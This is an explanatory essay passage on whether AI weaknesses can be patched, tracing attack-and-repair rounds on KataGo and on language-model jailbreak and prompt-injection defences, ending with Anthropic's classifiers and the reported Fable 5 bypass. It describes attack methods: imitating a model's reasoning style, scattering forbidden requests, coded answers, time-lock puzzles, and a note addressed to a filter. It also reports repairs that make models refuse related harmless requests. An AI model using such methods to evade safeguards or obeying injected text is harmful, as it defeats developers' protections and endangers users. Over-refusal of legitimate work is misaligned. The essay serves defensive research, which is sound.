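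Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could learn to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with four liberties might be counted as having eight. When Wu edited positions to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared.

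Wu was only a little over 70 percent confident in this account. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, so KataGo's training did little to favor a more complicated method that handles them.

### Repairs to KataGo and the attacks that followed

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic strategy was already under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This cost very little because volunteers were already running KataGo's training on their own computers, but it took months to work fully. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

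Wang's team trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks, and it went back to winning 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, contrasts this with the passing trick, which was easy to fix.

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, attacked the December 2023 network after a year of this retraining. One of their adversaries won 65 percent of games with another ring. A second won 91 percent at 512 visits with a new "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that the adversary had lost comes back to life.

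In February 2024, Wu added positions from both the new ring attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent and the gift attack's from 91 to 0 percent. Tseng's team then trained a third adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of its games.

| KataGo network | New training for the ring adversary | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
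|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 2,223 GPU-days | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each patch was much broader than a filter for one prompt. It stopped a whole attack method, since the adversary it targeted lost nearly every game afterwards. But none of the patches stopped the next adversary, and they don't protect anyone who still uses an old KataGo network.

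The attacks and repairs alternated as the patchability hypothesis predicts, but the repairs created little false security. In his 2023 announcement, Wu claimed only that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". The attackers shared their games with Wu and tested the retrained networks themselves, so nobody relied for long on results against an old adversary.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

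Wu used only a tiny share of attack positions in retraining, to protect KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng's team tried training more heavily against attacks. Their method, iterated adversarial training, applies the idea behind adversarial training on images to whole strategies. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played the adversary in 18 percent of its training games and itself in the rest.

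| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most KataGo search the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 visits |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 visits |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 visits |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 visits |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 visits |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 visits |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 visits |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 visits |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 visits |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

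In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 percent. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. Forgetting was therefore not the problem, although a commenter in the 2023 discussion had suggested that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while learning to avoid them in another, and repeat the cycle forever.

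The ninth adversary still won 59 percent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The retraining also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, and the original network beat the retrained one in 66 percent of games.

### Whether attacks became more expensive

If the contest were converging on security, attackers should need more compute each round to get the same result. The compute figures in the table seem to rise, from 238 GPU-days in the first round to about 1,000 in the last, and no later adversary reached training against 1,024 visits. But the rounds are hard to compare because the team used different stopping rules. They stopped the first two when KataGo's search made further games compute-intensive, and several later ones when progress was slow or the budget ran out. They later judged that about 420 GPU-days in round four had been unnecessary.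 The 238 GPU-days for round one is an estimate of the compute an efficient setup would have needed, and the actual run used 703.

The ninth adversary beat all the defended versions of KataGo, including those from rounds five, six and eight, so the weak attacks in those rounds don't show that KataGo was secure then. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor variations.

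Two other adversaries give better evidence that attacks came to need more compute. The team trained them against the final KataGo without using the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to. They won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The first took 1,401 GPU-days to train, whereas the original cyclic adversary had reached 94 percent at 4,096 visits after about 1,200. Nine rounds of retraining therefore made KataGo considerably harder for a new adversary to beat when KataGo searched deeply. It is unclear how much harder, because the original adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

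Wu's official networks show no such rise after the first repair. The adversaries trained against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both started from the one trained against the May 2023 network, so their training compute can be compared. The May 2024 adversary took 293 GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the December 2023 one, and won more often, even though its target had been through more retraining. Tseng's team attributes this to a better training schedule and luck in finding a good variation, and does not think the newer network was easier to beat. One training run per network is too few to separate luck from a real change in the compute needed.

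Across the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending, yet the last attack still worked. The defender's figure is also misleadingly low, because someone has to find an attack before the defender can train against it. A developer who runs all the rounds alone therefore needs enough computing for both sides.

### Changing the network's design

If Wu's explanation is right, a network that can compare distant points directly might count liberties correctly. Tseng's team tested this with a vision transformer, in which any two parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 percent at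 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat with a ring.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. Their mixed network lost 24 percent of games to the original cyclic adversary, while a purely convolutional network lost 70 percent. But the games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, and they did not train a new adversary against their network. KataGo had passed a similar test in 2023 before an adapted adversary beat it.

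According to KataGo's training site, the public training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but makes no claim about rings. The 2024 result suggests the weakness could remain after the change.

### Why the repairs stayed narrow

Of the 15 new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained, counting one for each of the nine rounds, 14 won by capturing a ring. This count overstates how much ring attacks dominate KataGo's weaknesses, because 13 of the 15 started from an adversary that already used them. The other two started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, and one found a ring attack while the other found the gift attack.

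One of the paper's two diagnoses is that defences generalise poorly. A beginner who learns to capture the inner group first can defend against every ring attack in the paper. The retrained KataGo handled the kinds of ring it had practised on, but still lost when an adversary changed the size or shape of the group inside.

They also blame a lack of diversity in training. In self-play, both sides have the same strength and habits, so neither learns to build the odd positions that would expose a shared mistake. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or training against a whole population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two population methods in a two-player setting. The methods generally made the trained players harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games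 against every one of these players.

Tseng and colleagues also mention defences that update while an attacker is still learning. Their attacks depended on a frozen opponent, and the original cyclic adversary played about a million training games. Updating the defence this way would not protect KataGo, because anyone can download a network and practise against it offline.

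## Published jailbreak defences for language models

Wu's retraining took months to make KataGo resist the original cyclic adversary. A chatbot's developer can respond faster by updating a filter instead of the chatbot itself. The filter is a separate model that reads each prompt first and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue for defending language models this way in *Rapid Response*. Outsiders had broken many static defences within hours of their release, so the team proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family after seeing a few examples of it.

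### Updating a filter from one example

The procedure begins when the developer notices a successful jailbreak. Peng's team assume that a slow review can detect a harmful answer, but only after the user has received it.

A language model then summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests. The team call this step jailbreak proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, though many were poor imitations. Finally, the developer updates the defence using the original jailbreak, the imitations and a set of harmless queries. The team compared five ways of doing this.

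| Method | What the update does | Performance on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on the new examples | Best of the five |
| Regex | Adds text patterns, written by a language model, that block matching prompts | Much worse than on the original strategy |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Much worse than on the original strategy |
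| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Smaller decline than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the rules to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original strategy |

The test covered six published jailbreak strategies and three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one strategy, a second language model keeps rewording a request until it works, and in another the attacker writes the request in code. For each strategy, the team also prepared a variant new to the defence, such as one using a different code.

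Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent on unseen variants. Most of this generalisation came from training the filter on imitations of the observed jailbreaks. When the team fine-tuned it on the observed jailbreaks alone, 12 percent of attacks across both test sets still succeeded. When they also made 1,000 attempts to imitate each strategy, about 1.3 percent succeeded.

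A defence that lets through 1.3 percent of attacks protects well against someone who tries once. But if every attempt had an independent 1.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.987^100). Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly where a single failure does little harm, so that the developer has time to react. They also warn that attackers who know the procedure may be able to design jailbreaks around it.

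All five methods made the chatbots refuse more harmless queries. The increase was smallest for guard fine-tuning, partly because the team adjusted the filter's threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their old level. The harmless queries used to train and test the filter both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team used a version screened for inappropriate content, which probably left few queries that resembled an attack.

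Later work suggests that the updates can be quick and take little compute. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best performance against new jailbreaks after a median of two training steps, and after 38 at most. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates and has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Automated agents monitor the traffic behind it for new forms of jailbreak and for kinds of harm that the filter does not yet cover.

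### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose October 2025 results were cited earlier as an example of false security, tested 12 defences that stayed fixed while the attacker adapted. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system reading it for a user will follow them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection.

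| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
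| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

By contrast, the MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2 percent attack success rate, and the Data Sentinel paper had reported that its detector missed almost no attacks. Nasr's team measured success rates as low as 1 percent when they ran a standard set of fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

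Each adaptive attack repeatedly proposes a prompt, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. The team automated this process in three ways. One follows gradients, another trains a language model by rewarding it for successful prompts, and the third keeps the best prompts and has a language model vary them. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to work.

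The MELON defence runs the model a second time on a substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. The automated search beat it 76 percent of the time with no information about this check and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 percent. The group's result doesn't show that a typical participant could break any defence. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

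The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one using its own procedure. The team also gave attackers a lot of computing power and, for the filters, let the automated search see how confident the filter was about each prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't normally see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers.

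### Why the earlier tests were misleading

Many of the original tests reused lists of old jailbreaks. Others ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Researchers had made the same mistakes with image classifiers, and Nasr's team judge that language-model defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade earlier.

Testing is also harder for language models. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out that an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, whereas people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but it may be unreliable, and if a company runs it, it may change between studies. Nasr's team checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

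Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images. Schwinn and colleagues note that even unrestricted automated attacks often fail on models that people can jailbreak, so the unlimited-attack check used for image defences does not work for text. A low attack success rate may therefore be due to a weak attack.

Automated attacks are improving, so finding the next successful attack takes less effort. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with full access to an open-weight safety filter wrote new attack algorithms with little human labour, mostly by recombining parts of more than 30 earlier ones. The new algorithms raised the best success rate from under 50 to 80 percent.

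Attackers often broke these defences soon after they were published. Nasr's team reported breaking MetaSecAlign about three months after its designers published it in July 2025. Peng and colleagues say outsiders broke Circuit Breakers within hours. This defence changes a model's internal signals when the model begins to produce harmful content. Nasr's team tested it again more than a year later, and their attack succeeded every time.

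### How both results can be true

Peng's team measured how many attacks similar to a known one a patch would stop, while Nasr's team tested whether a determined attacker could find any attack that got past a defence. A patch can stop nearly all variations on one jailbreak and fail to stop a different one, so a 99.6 percent reduction in Peng's test is compatible with a 95 percent attack success rate in Nasr's.

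The unseen variants in *Rapid Response* were also fixed in advance. Nobody studied the updated filter and designed a new attack against it, as Tseng's team did each time they retrained KataGo. In Nasr's experiment, by contrast, the attacker kept searching but the defences never changed. The operator of a hosted chatbot might notice thousands of failed attempts and update the filter or suspend the account before an attack worked. Neither study shows whether attacks take more effort over many rounds of patching.

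In tests reported in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), defences that were not updated did little to stop AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. It succeeded 98 percent of the time against an undefended system and 97.9 percent of the time against one protected by Llama Guard 3, a later version of the filter that Peng's team had fine-tuned so successfully. Against SafeHarbor, a newer defence that looks up relevant safety rules for each prompt, it still succeeded 93.4 percent of the time. *Self-Evolving Defense* attributes these results to the attacker learning from every refusal while a fixed defence learns nothing, and argues that defences should keep learning too.

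The twelve defences repeatedly gave false security, as the patchability hypothesis predicts, but the cause was weak testing rather than patching, as it was with image classifiers. Patching could make the problem worse at companies that use rapid response, because a developer who tests an updated filter on imitations of the last jailbreak will see excellent results but learn little about how the filter will handle the next one.

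### Harmless requests near a repaired failure

A broad patch risks blocking legitimate requests that resemble the attack. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PatchBench* by collecting 400 cases in which an open model had given usable help with a harmful request. They began with 27,870 prompts from public jailbreak collections, ran the suitable ones on eight models, and kept the 50 clearest failures for each model after checking them by hand.

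For each failure, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five kept the structure of the original but asked for something harmless, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question. After a good repair, the repaired model should refuse the 19 harmful prompts and answer the 10 harmless ones.

The team tested four repair methods based on activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without altering its parameters. All four use it to make refusal more likely. AST, the simplest, pushes towards refusal on every prompt. CAST does so only when the signals match a chosen pattern, AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a push designed to leave ordinary requests unaffected. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1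 8B, a small model from Meta. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Related harmless prompts answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST barely changed the MMLU score but made the model refuse about a quarter of the related harmless prompts that it would otherwise have answered. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed these refusals. AdaSteer had the opposite effect on a Mistral model, lowering its score by only 3 points on the related harmless prompts but by nearly 12 on MMLU.

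Some repairs make a model refuse far fewer harmless prompts than others do. With AlphaSteer, the smallest model tested refused 93 percent of harmful prompts, up from 40 percent, and still answered 94 percent of the related harmless ones, though its MMLU score fell by about 5 points. With AST, Google's Gemma 3 4B answered only 28 percent of the related harmless prompts.

These figures describe requests close to a known failure, which are a small share of most people's use but may be a large share for a toxicologist or a security engineer. The figures also come from steering small open models. A fine-tuned filter might be more selective, but *Rapid Response* tested its filters on ordinary conversations, so its results don't show whether this is true. Canesse and colleagues leave open how the damage adds up when a developer repairs many failures in the same model.

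### The argument that some prompt always works

If no patch could ever cover the whole class of jailbreaks, better testing and faster updates would only slow attackers down. The best-known argument for this view comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

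P₋ is a source that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights of both sources. If the bad source is much more likely than the good one to produce the prompt's text, the model continues as the bad source would.

Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by at least e^β on average. Wolf's team score behaviour from −1 to +1 and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad source's level, or below it, with a length of

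(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences.

If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a required prompt length of (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.7 sentences. These values of α and β lie within the ranges the team estimated for real models. If further training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the required length would rise only to about 6.1 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one also adds only about 1.4 sentences. Training can therefore make bad behaviour extremely rare without making it hard to prompt, unless α reaches exactly zero.

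The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find such a prompt, but in their experiments Wolf and colleagues produced some by fine-tuning a copy of the model to misbehave and sampling text from it. About three sentences of this text changed the behaviour of Llama 2 13B, an open chatbot. But the behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, were much milder than giving instructions for a weapon.

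The theorem also assumes that the good and bad sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the developer does not intervene while the model runs. It still applies after retraining, because the new version is another mixture with its own α and β. The team acknowledge that it might not apply if the developer strictly limits prompt length.

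The theorem covers only the model's own output, so it might not apply to a model with an outside filter either. The prompts in the proof are samples of bad behaviour, which filters are built to detect, and a filter can block every answer, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 answers always returns one of them. The results for PIGuard and the others show that filters are still not secure, but their failures come from errors in the filters and do not follow from this theorem.

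### How models identify who is giving instructions

A more recent argument concerns prompt injection and jailbreaks that work by impersonation. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any web pages it reads as one stream of text, with tags marking the source of each part. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models rely on those tags.

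They placed identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal signals. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. It gave the reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning, both with the correct tags and when the whole conversation was inside user tags. The wording of a passage evidently affected the internal signals far more than its tag did.

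An attacker can exploit this by writing text in the style of a more trusted source. Imitations of a model's reasoning worked about 60 percent of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted at least 96 percent of standard attacks. Removing the imitated style but keeping the same arguments cut the rate from 61 to 10 percent. The researchers also ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained an injected command meant to make an AI agent leak a file. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the trials where the probe scored the command least like a user's words and in 70 percent of the trials where it scored the command most like a user's words.

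Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences memorise known attacks, which leaves developers playing "perpetual whack-a-mole". Patching can also damage the model. Training a model to distrust any text that resembles reasoning also makes it distrust its own reasoning, because it cannot reliably tell the two apart.

The experiments are strong evidence about current models, but they don't prove that the problem is permanent. The team used probes on only four open models, and the paper does not explain how a developer might train a model to keep sources properly separate. Ye went further in a July 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, seeing "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable", according to an extract in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*.

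Ordinary software outside the model can avoid this weakness because it can track where each piece of text came from. For example, it could block any file upload the user had not requested, however convincing the web page was. A filter that is a language model may have the same weakness as the model it protects. Peng's team had to get past such a filter to run one of their attacks, and did so by adding a note addressed to it.

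### Limits on outside filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, an encrypted message that is quick to create but that nobody can open without a long computation. An attacker hides a harmful request inside the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter does not.

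The result holds only if such puzzles are secure, which cryptographers widely assume but have not proved. It also requires a model that will find the puzzle, solve it and carry out the hidden request. Ball's team built a model to do this and accept that its behaviour is contrived, but they note that attackers have sometimes used contrived weaknesses in other software to commit real thefts. The theorem does not cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or access to its internal signals. Matching the model's computing power is expensive, and Ball's team add that the developer would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

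Filtering the model's answers avoids the puzzle, because the attacker can use harmful content only if it appears in the answer. The team prove a second theorem about output filters, but it applies only where the harm is hard to recognise from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. They say an output filter is easy to build when the harm is obvious, as with plain instructions for making a bomb.

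## Claude Fable 5: one reported jailbreak, a withdrawal and a patch

Anthropic uses filters outside its Claude models to stop jailbreaks. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past the filters on a new model, Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline. Anthropic retrained a filter and restored access on 1 July. It also published dates and some test results, so outsiders can partly judge how well the patch worked in a widely used product.

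### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version of the filters. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the job.

Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples. Rapid response, by contrast, starts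 from a jailbreak that someone has already used.

A chatbot produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the user sees them as they appear. The output classifier therefore has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. Sharma's team trained it to minimise this loss:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ over T′ of BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens))

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's estimate of y after T′ tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team added to stabilise training, and λ sets its weight. If p passes a threshold at any point, the system cuts the answer off.

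Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, they had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma's team estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

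The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. A later version, built on a smaller model, refused more than 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7 percent more computation.

Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge in February 2025. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (Zou and Hausenloy, 2025) reports that four participants had passed all eight levels after five days, one of them with a universal jailbreak that needed no changes between questions. Participants therefore beat the classifiers within about ten days of the paper's publication, although the prototype in the earlier red-team test had refused much more readily than later versions.

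### The second version

A year later, Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reported two kinds of further attack that worked on the company's own system. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless text and has the chatbot reassemble it. In the other, the chatbot answers in coded language that looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the question. Such attacks also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

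The team responded by replacing the old pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the question. This makes coded language easier to recognise. The new classifier took 50 percent more compute to run than the old pair, so the team put a lighter classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. In the final version, that first stage is a probe that uses the chatbot's internal signals and needs almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

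Training the probe raised a difficulty, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. An ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate for those words towards 50 percent. Cunningham's team instead gave the penalty at each token t the weight

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ over s of e^(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's suspicion score at that token, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and three tokens that score 0, 0 and 4, the third carries 96 percent of the penalty. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

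The table compares four designs. An attack counts as high-risk here if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
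| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the fall in successful attacks is less certain because the numbers are so small. If the final design were no more secure than the first, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would still have about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

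The time testers needed didn't rise steadily from one design to the next either. Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours on average, and the only attack to do so on the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk attacks on the two-stage design took 33 hours on average, and the single one on the final design took 30. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, despite 1,736 hours of attacks on the final one and a longer series of attempts on its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

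### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block many hacking-related requests. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

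| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model. In the early evening the government bars all foreign nationals from using either version, and by about 10 p.m. users have lost access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
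| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier. |

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, gives the fullest public account of the bypass. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, working by hand in several steps. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work that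 a coding model ought to do.

Anthropic made a similar case on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one such finding. It later tested other models on the same code, and several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

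David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's public account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that any way to operate a cyberweapon was serious. According to a press report, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), the National Security Agency had reviewed the matter and believed that someone could strip away Fable 5's safeguards.

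Accounts of the alleged refusal conflict. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, describing Anthropic's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Both sides could be describing that conversation honestly. The order may also have had other motives, since Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links it to suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

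Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how much risk the method poses, because someone who can get Fable 5 to do one blocked task might be able to use the same approach on harder code, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained it unlocked dangerous ones, but the officials have not published a test that would settle the disagreement.

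The dispute was partly over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass that only unlocks requests within the margin gets past a classifier without obtaining anything Anthropic considers dangerous. By that standard, Amazon had found a minor jailbreak. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a simpler view, judging by his title, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026).

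### What the patch achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

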